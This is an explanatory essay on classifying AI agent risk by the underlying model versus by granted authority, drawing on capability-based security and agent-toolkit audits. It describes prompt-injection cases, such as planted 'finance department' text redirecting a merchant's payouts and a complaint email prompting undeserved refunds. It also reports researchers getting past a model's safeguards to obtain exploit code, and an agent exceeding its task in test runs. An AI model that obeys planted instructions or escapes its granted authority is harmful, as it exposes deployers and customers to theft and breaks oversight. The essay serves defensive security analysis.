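# Classifying AI agent risk by granted authority rather than by underlying model

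## Two ways to say how risky an agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions as well as text. For example, an agent can refund a customer by writing a refund command in the format a payment system accepts. Companies run agents that edit software, answer customers and operate cloud servers, and the people who regulate, insure or approve these agents need a way to say how risky each one is. Some people judge the risk by the underlying model, looking at how much computation went into training it or how well it does on tests of hacking. Others judge it by what the agent is allowed to do, meaning which accounts it can reach and how much it can spend. Computer security researchers have worked on the second matter for about half a century, in a field called capability-based security. It covers how to give a program only the power it needs and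 how to take that power back. Nobody designed it for language models, and it is an open question whether it can provide a principled way to classify agents.

A refund assistant at an online shop, for example, reads customers' email, looks up their orders, and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without anyone's approval. The model is the part that reads an email and picks the next step. The tools are the functions the model can call to fetch mail, query the order database, and issue refunds. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give those tools access to systems such as the mail server or the payment provider. Ordinary software passes the model's output to the tools, feeds back the results, enforces the 200-euro limit, and keeps the logs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) divides an agent in nearly the same way, as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P): the model, the tools,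 the execution environment, and the authority and privileges available to the agent.

In Goel's notation, a pure classification by model depends only on M, so the refund assistant and an agent that administers a hospital's servers get the same class if they use the same model. A pure classification by authority depends only on P, so the refund assistant keeps its class when the shop switches to a stronger or cheaper model.

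### Classifying by model

Most of the law so far classifies risk by the underlying model. The EU's AI Act has a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs in this class if benchmarks and other technical methods show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high impact once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. California's law on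 frontier models starts at 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

Training compute is a crude measure, but it is available early. Companies book the hardware for large training runs in advance, so, as the European Commission points out in its published answers on the Act, a provider can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission expects an estimate before a large run starts. It uses compute because it takes such a large amount to indicate a model that could affect the whole EU market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Probably the best argument for classifying by model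 is that a skill such as writing malware goes wherever the model goes. Thousands of firms may build agents on one model, and a check on its maker covers all of them.

A regulator can also test for the skill directly instead of using the proxy. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers who join the voluntary scheme would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration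 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Ten days after signing that order, the government classified two models by name. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered non-citizens on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The directive was not based on a general category of models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department's export bureau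 rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A report from Amazon researchers alarmed the government. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

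Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the result doesn't resolve the government's concern. A safeguard failure matters more when the model is, by Anthropic's description, better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other. Still, the behavior in the Amazon report did not distinguish the two restricted models from the many that stayed on sale.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW's account of a letter from the commerce secretary. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model, so in the US a safeguard was enough to move a model out of the restricted class. The European Commission, by contrast, holds that mitigations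 generally don't change a model's systemic-risk status. It also treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably be one entry on its list.

Even the European scheme gives some weight to an agent's authority. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Alongside parameter counts and user numbers, the annex lists the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission has confirmed that tool use can be decisive. But the label still applies to the model, so the refund assistant and the hospital agent share it, since the Act has no separate category for agents. A different chapter of the Act classifies individual systems by the purpose that the provider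 specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. But systems with the same purpose can differ in authority. An assistant limited to 200 euros and one that can empty the shop's bank account may both have the purpose of handling refunds.

### Classifying by granted authority

Article 51 and the executive order use "capabilities" to mean skill, or what a model is good enough to do. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. A private link to a shared document is close to this, since anyone who has the link can open the document and nobody else can even refer to it. In this sense, a model may hold hundreds of capabilities or none, however skilled it is. Writers on agents switch between the two meanings, sometimes within a paragraph, so from here on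 *ability* means skill and *capability* keeps its security meaning.

Granted authority is the set of actions on resources that someone has deliberately allowed an agent to take. The refund assistant is allowed to read the support mailbox, query orders, and issue refunds of up to 200 euros. That limit applies to each refund, so if nobody has capped the number of refunds, the assistant could issue a thousand at the limit, for a total of 200,000 euros.

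The main reason for classifying by this list is that much harm requires neither a clever model nor broken software. Goel, who works at Microsoft, assumes an agent that is "benign but fallible", infrastructure that works as designed, and attackers who can only influence what the agent reads. Harm can still occur because people give agents more authority than the task requires. In one of Goel's scenarios, a company-wide assistant runs on enterprise credentials. An employee with no access to a certain code repository asks the assistant to fetch something from it, and the assistant, which has access, does so. An attacker who takes over that employee's account can do the same. The company created this vulnerability when it issued the credentials, regardless of which model it later chose.

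Authority is also the part that the deployer controls. The shop can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can lower a refund limit the same afternoon. Security specialists seem to think the area needs work: Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, whose ranking put permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for the field. (One of the paper's twelve authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, a conflict that the paper discloses.)

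In capability-based security, least authority is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its current task needs. The refund assistant, for example, needs access to the support mailbox but not the chief executive's. Ambient authority, by contrast, consists of rights that a program has because of the account it runs under and can use just by naming a resource. If the shop runs the assistant under the finance department's account, the assistant can open the payroll file by naming it, even though nobody decided that it should have access.

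Attenuation means passing on a narrower version of a right one holds. For example, the assistant might let a translation program read one Polish email but not the rest of the mailbox. Revocation means ending a right after granting it, as when the shop withdraws the power to refund after the holiday rush. If the shop forgets, the right that still works after the task has ended is called residual authority.

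Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer writes in a complaint about shoes that staff have approved a 200-euro refund on each of the orders listed below, and the assistant pays the refunds. The customer had no right to issue refunds but got the assistant to do it, without stealing a password. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it, a term that comes from an accident with a compiler.

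One weakness of measuring risk by granted authority, which Goel's assumptions hide, is that what an agent is permitted to do may differ from what it can cause. Its effective authority is everything it can in fact cause, including through other people, other programs or flaws in its enclosure. Goel gives an example in which the enclosure has no flaw. A coding agent is confined to a restricted container but is allowed to start the company's automated build process. That process runs outside the container, with production passwords and the right to deploy software, and it executes scripts the agent can write. The refund assistant can also act indirectly, on a smaller scale, if it can email an accountant who carries out its requests. If the enclosure does have flaws, effective authority depends partly on whether the model can find them, so the model's ability again affects the risk.

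### Three tests for a classification

Sorting agents into red, amber and green is easy, and several published scoring schemes do something similar. A principled classification should meet conditions that don't depend on its inventor's taste, and three such conditions seem reasonable.

Adding authority should never lower the class. If P and P′ are two sets of permissions and P′ includes everything in P, then class(P) ≤ class(P′). An assistant that can refund up to 500 euros can also refund 200, so it must not rank below one limited to 200. This condition stops a deployer from improving a rating by adding tools. Safeguards may still lower the class. If the shop requires a manager's approval for each refund, for example, it has narrowed the right to refund. Read access to a database of known fraudsters is a harder case, because it is extra authority but might well improve the assistant's decisions.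 The condition doesn't let that improvement lower the class, on the ground that the class should reflect what could happen if the agent misused all its rights. Someone who wants the class to track average losses could fairly object. Classifying agents by training compute satisfies the condition, since new tools leave the compute unchanged, but so does putting every agent in one class.

The class should also be computable from facts available before deployment, because a rating that arrives after a loss can't prevent it. Training compute meets this requirement very well. Tests of ability come later because they need a trained model, but they can still be run before release. Under the American framework the benchmark is secret, so a developer has to ask the government for the result. The June directive doesn't meet the requirement at all, because Anthropic had released both models on 9 June,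 three days before the order, and the reason for restricting them was something people had got one of them to do. Granted authority should meet it, because the shop has to record the assistant's permissions somewhere before the assistant starts handling email. In practice someone must also trace the ambient rights of the account it runs under, and repeat the exercise whenever the permissions change.

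The last test is whether the class predicts harm, with agents in higher classes causing more harm or worse harm. Similarly, under Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technology makes them outdated, which implies that a fixed number of operations will predict less well each year.

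Evidence for classifying by authority has to come from comparing one model under different permissions and different models under the same permissions. Goel ran a small version of the first comparison. An agent built on GPT-5.1 had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran it through four scenarios, ten times each without defenses and ten times each with a light defense, and counted the runs in which it went beyond its task, whether or not that would have caused damage. Without defenses, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs where reading and writing files would have been enough. In another scenario, it followed instructions planted in a repository in 90% of runs. It went beyond its task in every run of the two scenarios where commands and scripts could reach secrets.

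The defenses reduced these rates substantially. Two of them took away authority, one by removing tools from the permitted list and the other by removing secrets from the environment. This is decent evidence that permissions matter, at least in a toy setting with ten runs per cell. The experiment doesn't address the second comparison, because Goel tested only GPT-5.1. Another model with the same five tools might never have used the shell.

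## A compiler that overwrote the billing file

The confused deputy got its name from an accident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. A customer ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and the run destroyed the company's billing records, which the customer had no right to write to.

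The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Customers started it with a RUN command and could name a file to receive debugging output. While it ran, the compiler had the rights of the customer who started it, so it could write to that customer's files. Tymshare's programmers wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler an extra right called a home files license, which let it write to any file in its own directory.

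SYSX also held BILL, the billing file. One customer learned the name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had a license to write in SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

None of the obvious fixes works. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse names in SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. Refusing the name BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Moving BILL to another directory wouldn't be enough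 either, since a customer could still type STAT and wipe out the statistics.

Tymshare then changed the operating system. A new system call let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could ask for the debugging file under the customer's authority alone, and a request for BILL would fail. This worked for two sources of authority, but some applications needed more. Things other than files also needed protecting, and the changes spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already messy, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s by Hardy's last count. New permissions opened holes in secure programs, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked.

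Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. This is a clear case for classifying by authority, because a rating based on the quality of the compiler's code would have been the same before and after the license.

Hardy argues that the fault arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the license, and its programmers could not specify which one a given write should use. The operating system allowed a write if either source covered it, so the compiler could use the license's permission to write to a file the customer had named.

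Hardy's remedy is to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants the right to access it. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, which the statistics code uses. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it, and the debugging code uses that capability. The compiler doesn't use file names, and the operating system applies no rule about SYSX. A customer without a capability for BILL can't direct debugging output to it.

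Hardy had an interest in promoting capability-based operating systems, because he worked for Key Logic, which made one called KeyKOS. He gave no figures for his remark that such systems usually turned out smaller than their rivals, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

### The same table with different results

Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists don't solve the problem. An access list is a list attached to a resource that says who may use it, and most operating systems protect files in roughly this way. Suppose Tymshare had applied least authority, dropped the home files license and let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. The rights would look like this:

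| | Customer's output file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler | write | write | none |

Each column of the table is an access list, and each row is a list of capabilities. Because the rows and columns hold the same information, many researchers concluded that the two kinds of system were equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro set out to refute this in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). The security researcher David Wagner agreed to go on record as having believed it until one of the three persuaded him otherwise.

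The compiler is a counterexample to the belief. With access lists, a customer can name STAT as the file for debugging output, and the system lets the compiler overwrite the statistics because the compiler is on STAT's list. With capabilities, the customer would have to supply a reference to STAT and doesn't have one, so the attack fails even though the table is the same. In the notation of the first section, two programs can have the same P and be exposed to different attacks. A classification by authority therefore has to record how a program selects its rights as well as which rights it has.

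Miller and colleagues trace the difference to where each system stores its references. An access list is stored with the file and refers to users, so users need a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name that anyone can type. A program holds a capability that refers to the file, so the capability can both name the file and authorize access to it. They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

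They find two more differences in practice. Whoever edits an access list has to know all the users on it, so designers keep the users few and stable, typically one per human account. Every program a person starts then gets the same rights, whereas a capability system can give each running copy of a program its own rights. The systems also differ in who can change rights, since a resource's owner edits its access list, while the holder of a capability can pass it on. The table shows neither difference because it covers a single moment and omits the rules by which rights change.

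*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows that ordinary Unix systems contain both styles, using two commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any names, it needs the right to open every file the user can. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes the program two open connections, which are all the authority the job requires. The cat program still runs with the user's full rights, so the second command shows only how little authority would be enough.

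### Alice, Bob and Carol

Most capability systems treat every program and every resource as an object, and objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold. Suppose Alice is the refund assistant, Bob is a translation program, and Carol is an email in Polish. Alice holds references to Bob and Carol. Bob has no reference to Carol and can't forge one.

Alice now sends Bob a translation request containing the reference to Carol. From then on, Bob can read Carol. Alice needed a reference to Carol to pass on and a reference to Bob to send it to him. A shop that distrusts the translation program can therefore prevent the transfer by never giving Alice a reference to Bob.

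Miller and Shapiro sum up the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, nothing that happens inside either group can create one. So an analyst can find the limit of what a program may ever reach by mapping and following the references, without knowing how the programs behave. This can reliably rule out access to a resource, but otherwise shows only that the program might reach it.

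This is useful for classification because the deployer can work out the limit before switching anything on. Also, adding a reference can only add paths, so a class based on reachable resources never falls when an agent gets more authority. The drawback is that there may be many "maybe"s. A program connected to everything through a very cautious intermediary looks the same on the drawing as one connected through a careless intermediary.

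The rule also depends on keeping references separate from ordinary data. In 1984 Boebert described an attack on a capability system that held secret and non-secret files. A program with low clearance stores its write permission for a non-secret file inside that file, as if it were text. A program with high clearance can read the file, pick up the permission, and use it to copy secrets into the file. Boebert concluded that a pure capability system couldn't keep secrets from leaking to programs with low clearance.

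Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store text. In most capability systems, reading data and receiving references are separate operations, so a designer can let a program read data across a boundary without letting it receive references. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, suggests that both sides can be right, because they describe systems that draw different distinctions. That seems fair, but Boebert's argument still matters. The private link to a shared document, the earlier example of an everyday capability, is just a string of characters. Anyone who has it can paste it into an email, and a diagram of who holds which reference will not show where it went.

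### Taking access back

Capability systems can revoke access, even though only Bob can delete a reference once he holds it. Redell described how in 1974, and Miller and colleagues explain his method with the same characters. Several researchers inferred from Bob's control over the reference that revocation was impossible.

Alice creates two small objects, F and R, and gives Bob a reference to F instead of the reference to Carol. F forwards every message to R, which forwards it to Carol, so Bob can use F exactly as if it were Carol. Alice keeps R. When the translation is finished, Alice tells R to drop its reference to Carol, and messages sent to F no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed F on to a fourth program, Ted, then Ted loses access at the same moment, and Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists.

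A forwarder can also filter requests. One that passes on requests to read but drops requests to delete gives Bob an attenuated right. A forwarder between the refund assistant and the payment system could reject any refund above 200 euros and shut down after the twentieth refund in a day. This would cap the daily total, which a limit on single refunds alone does not do.

In a footnote, Miller and Shapiro warn that the method works only if Carol never gives its users a direct reference to itself. If Carol answers one of Bob's messages with such a reference, Bob can bypass F from then on. Alice also can't take back what Bob has already read, and Bob may have kept a copy.

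Forwarders make the permission records harder to interpret too. Miller and Shapiro discuss a 1984 proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. If somebody tampers with Carol, Bob won't be on the list, because he only had permission to use F. By following good practice, Alice hid Bob from the investigation. Anyone who classifies an agent from its recorded permissions has the same problem. They can follow every connection and overestimate what the agent can do, or read the forwarders' code, which gives a tighter answer but takes more work.

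### Steering a deputy without handing it anything

Hardy's remedy prevents a customer from pointing the compiler at a file the customer can't write to, but the customer can still influence what the compiler does with files it has its own capabilities for. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that this gap exists, using what they believe is the first formal definition of the attack.

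They designed a tiny programming language in which every memory location has an owner and owners have ranks. Code may write to a location only if its own rank is at least the owner's. In the capability version of the language, code can't even obtain a reference for writing to a location above its rank. A program in this language has a slot for the attacker's code, which runs at a low rank. The program counts as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker would like to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

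1. The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker puts in the slot.
2. The attacker's code, running alone, could have written that final value there.

The attacker has no influence on the location if the first condition holds, and doesn't need a deputy if the second does.

Now take a privileged program that consists of one line:

*if A is true, write 41 to H; otherwise write 42 to H*

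The attacker may write to A but not to H. The attacker can still put 41 into H by setting A to true, or 42 by setting A to false. The first condition fails because the result depends on the attacker. The second fails, assuming H didn't already hold the value, because the attacker's code can't write to H. So this is a confused-deputy attack, and capabilities don't prevent it, because the attacker passed only a true or false value, not a reference, and the privileged program used a reference to H that it was entitled to hold.

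Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, in contrast to the explicit designation in Hardy's story, where the attacker supplies the name of the target. In another of their examples, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker can't, which resembles an attack on a database through a web form. In the refund shop, A might be a customer's answer when asked whether the shoes arrived damaged, and H the decision to pay. Prompt injection can work on an agent in the same way, since the attacker supplies only text and the agent uses its own right to pay.

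They also proved that capabilities are sufficient under certain restrictions. Privileged code must contain no references to the protected locations that interest the attacker, and the memory must contain none when the program starts. In other words, a deputy is safe if it has no privileges the attacker would want to abuse. They acknowledge that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The restrictions would exclude Hardy's compiler, which needs its reference to STAT.

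One could object that the definition is too broad. A customer who submits a longer program gets a larger bill, and so influences BILL without being able to write to it, which would make every paying customer an attacker. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark code as endorsed if it acts on someone else's input on purpose, and the definition excludes endorsed code. But somebody has to decide which code to endorse, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

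People who build capability systems disagree about whether such cases are confused deputies. In June 2025, Karp posted a puzzle to a mailing list under the title *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025). Alice keeps one file for each letter of the alphabet and adds every word to the files for the letters it contains. She asks Bob's service where each word belongs, and Bob, who is malicious, names the wrong file. One reader answered that Bob was a malicious trustee and wasn't confusing a deputy. Karp thought capabilities would solve the problem, because Alice could give Bob references to the right files only. Mike Stay replied that the references would keep Bob away from Alice's other files but wouldn't keep wrong words out of the word files, unless Alice made each reference check the word before writing it.

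Stay seems to me to have the better argument, whatever the problem is called. In 2003, Miller and colleagues claimed only that one common type of attack, in which a malicious party names a resource it isn't supposed to access, can't occur when names and rights are inseparable. The 2016 theorem doesn't contradict that claim, but it refutes the stronger belief that capabilities make deputies impossible to confuse.

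### Keeping track of where data came from

The trouble in the one-line program comes from the attacker's influence on A, so Rajani and colleagues track influence directly. They give every value a label that records the lowest-ranking source that contributed to it. When a program reads a location the attacker can write to, the result gets a low label, and so does anything computed from it.

Labels on values alone don't catch the one-line program, because 41 and 42 are constants in the privileged code and the attacker contributed to neither. The full version of the scheme also keeps a label for the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch of an "if", this label drops to the label of the condition, then goes back up when the branch ends. Before each write, the system takes the lowest of three labels (for the value, for the reference to the target, and for the current point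 in the program) and refuses the write if that label ranks below the target's owner. In the example, A has a low label, so every point inside the "if" does too, and the write to H fails. With this tracking, no program in the language is open to a confused-deputy attack, apart from code that a programmer has endorsed. CaMeL, a defense for AI agents, also relies on tracking where data came from.

Full tracking also blocks harmless programs. It blocks the same one-line program even when no attacker is involved, because a low-ranking location affects a high-ranking one. The 2016 paper compares the schemes on ten small programs, five with an attack and five without. Ordinary access control let all five attacks through. Full tracking stopped all five, but also stopped two of the harmless programs. Tracking values but not branches has much less overhead, but it guarantees safety only for a restricted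 set of programs.

A later paper, *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), takes the same direction, using the example of a currency exchange that runs as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. A user calls the exchange and supplies a function for collecting the user's payment. An attacker instead supplies the exchange's own payout function, so the exchange pays out money when it should collect it. Attacks of this general kind have cost millions of dollars. The exchange has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, because anyone can name the payout function without having the right to use it.

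Ren and colleagues propose treating any call through a user-supplied function as coming from an untrusted context. The payout function accepts calls only from trusted contexts, so it refuses these calls. The check runs entirely inside the exchange's own code because the exchange can't control what an attacker's program does. They proved, and checked in the Lean proof assistant, that with such checks an attacker who lies about what a function does is no better off than one who follows the rules. Their model covers unauthorized changes but not leaks of secrets.

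Gallo states a similar idea purely in terms of authority. If an event e has two causes, p and q, then the authority available at e is at most what both causes carry (C(e) ⊆ C(p) ∩ C(q)). In the Tymshare case, this rule blocks the debugging write, as Hardy wanted. The customer's request is one cause of that write, and the customer has no right to BILL, so the write fails however much authority the compiler has. But the request is also a cause of the entry in STAT, since the compiler wouldn't have been running without it, and the customer has no right to STAT either, so the rule would block the statistics too. Gallo allows explicit exceptions, so someone at Tymshare would still have to decide that the compiler may write to STAT on behalf of customers who can't write to it themselves.

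## A payment agent that trusts what it reads

If a customer's email has steered the refund assistant's model, only the ordinary software between the model and the payment system can still stop the refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined how three common toolkits handle this step. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general frameworks for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

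### Which tools, and which calls

A developer can restrict an agent by choosing which tools the model sees. The shop might offer a refund tool and leave out the tool that deletes customer records. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, but "tool gating" is less confusing because the model gets a list of tool names, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. The developer can also use per-call authorization, which checks the actual values in each call before the tool runs. An assistant that has the refund tool would then still need authorization to send 180 euros to a particular account for a particular order.

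The frameworks can also check that values have the right type, for example that the amount is a number and the account is a string of characters. This doesn't help against fraud, because the attacker's account number is a string of characters too.

Mellafe Zuvic examined fixed versions of each toolkit's public code for a default check that validates the values the model supplies before a tool runs and blocks the call if anything goes wrong. All three toolkits had tool gating, but none had such a check. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the shape of the input, and then runs the tool. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose the permitted actions and use a restricted key to limit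 what the agent can do in the Stripe account. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

The audit covers only defaults. Developers can add a human approval step in LangChain or LlamaIndex, and Stripe may run further checks on its own servers, which Mellafe Zuvic couldn't inspect. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the toolkits contain vulnerabilities in the formal sense. That seems right, because a framework's programmers can't know which bank accounts a shop wants to pay.

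Given the audit, a list of tools is too coarse for classifying agents by authority. Suppose two shops give their assistants the same refund tool. One shop enforces the 200-euro limit in code, and the other states it only in the model's instructions. Both assistants have the same granted authority on paper, but the second assistant's effective authority extends to whatever the payment key allows.

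### The redirected payout

Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration uses a merchant's agent with two tools. One issues refunds, and the other changes the bank account that receives the merchant's takings. To steal the takings, an attacker plants a message in something the agent will read. The message is worded as a routine update from the finance department and includes a new account number.

To make the test repeatable, Mellafe Zuvic fed the software a fixed model output naming the attacker's account instead of trying to persuade a model. LangChain's normal process ran the tool and changed the account. A companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap. The merchant's systems were mock-ups, so no money moved.

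Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical request through ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. ScopeGate doesn't use a language model. It applies these checks in order and blocks the call at the first failure:

1. The tool must appear in the operator's policy. A misspelled name, or a tool the model discovered by itself, fails here.
2. Each restricted value must be on the operator's list for it. The list of payout accounts contains only the merchant's own account.
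3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the operator requires protection against repeats, the call must come with an idempotency key, a code that lets a payment system recognize a second copy of the same request. Trusted software supplies the key, not the model.
5. ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every check above, and any error along the way counts as a refusal.

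The payout request failed the second check, so the tool never ran.

In the current version of ScopeGate, the third check requires the amount to lie within the range, so it rejects NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that just blocks amounts greater than 200 will let it through. An early version of ScopeGate had this bug.

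All of this depends on the model being unable to influence the policy. Planted text can change the account in the model's payment request, but it can't change the list that ScopeGate checks the account against. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. If a model helped to write the list of approved accounts, an attacker could use planted text to change the list instead.

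The published procedure keeps no running total, so a thousand refunds of 200 euros, each with a fresh key, would all pass. A forwarder that counts refunds, like the one in the previous section, would stop them.

The list of accounts has the same weakness as the access lists in the compiler story. Suppose a platform handles payouts for two shops and both shops' accounts are on the list. The owner of one shop could plant text that redirects the other's payouts to their own account, and the second check would pass. If someone anticipates this problem, the platform can avoid it by loading a separate list for each shop.

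### How good the zeros are

ScopeGate blocked every unauthorized call in the tests. In the first test, it blocked all 48 prepared calls, which used tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names and odd amounts. In the second, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal before it tried again. ScopeGate blocked its 29 unauthorized attempts and allowed its two harmless calls. The other nine attempts were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

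ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so 0 of 29 is not an estimate of a failure rate. The uncertainty is about untested calls, as with NaN. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests and used mock payments throughout. Ten legitimate calls are also far too few to show that a busy shop could work under such a policy.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a much larger test of the same idea on newer models. Members of the public had competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to persuade a simulated bank's agent to make forbidden transfers. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, with and without a check between the model and the transfer tool. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and not others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs,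 although 25,370 of those runs still ended in a payment to an approved recipient.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and disclosed this. The measurement leaves little room for bias, since it only records whether money reached a recipient who wasn't on the list, and the data are public. The result is also nearly guaranteed by the design, because a program that compares every recipient with a list will stop payments to anyone else, provided the list is right and no transfer bypasses the program. The other column contains most of the useful information. It shows that very few people found an attack that worked, but those who did could use it repeatedly. The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 attackers' sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of them.

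### What the model adds

Mellafe Zuvic used a companion benchmark of 27 models to find out how often models attempt such calls. The planted text presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high-volume routine work, attempted an unauthorized call at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These figures count attempts, not completed thefts, because the test environment blocked real consequences.

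Suppose an attacker sends the refund assistant a thousand emails, each asking for an undeserved refund of 200 euros, and nothing checks the calls. The shop can lose at most 200,000 euros, whichever model it uses. If the mean rates carried over, it would lose about 120,600 euros with a typical cheap model and 37,800 with a typical flagship. Classifying the agent by authority alone gives the correct maximum loss but misses this threefold difference in expected loss. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, the security company Snyk defines risk as impact times likelihood. In its account, impact depends mainly on what the agent can reach, and likelihood depends on the context, the model and the attacker.

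The averages hide a lot of variation, though. Mellafe Zuvic reports high outliers in both groups and gives no confidence interval for the difference. Some of the models are also old, including GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024 and attempted the unauthorized call every time. Price may not be the best way to divide models. Taktile (2026) tested 16 models on a simulated lending task and found that provider predicted vulnerability better than tier or generation did. OpenAI's models resisted 99.6% of attacks on average. Taktile has a commercial interest too, since it was also testing its own defense.

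How often a model attempts the unauthorized call also depends on how the attacker words the request. Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the demand was crude and in 45.9% when the same demand was disguised as part of the task. Gemma 3 12B went from zero to 57.1%. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, became more vulnerable to the disguised request in English and less vulnerable in Spanish, although Mellafe Zuvic warns that formatting problems could explain the Spanish result. So a classification that includes the model can't use a single rate for each model.

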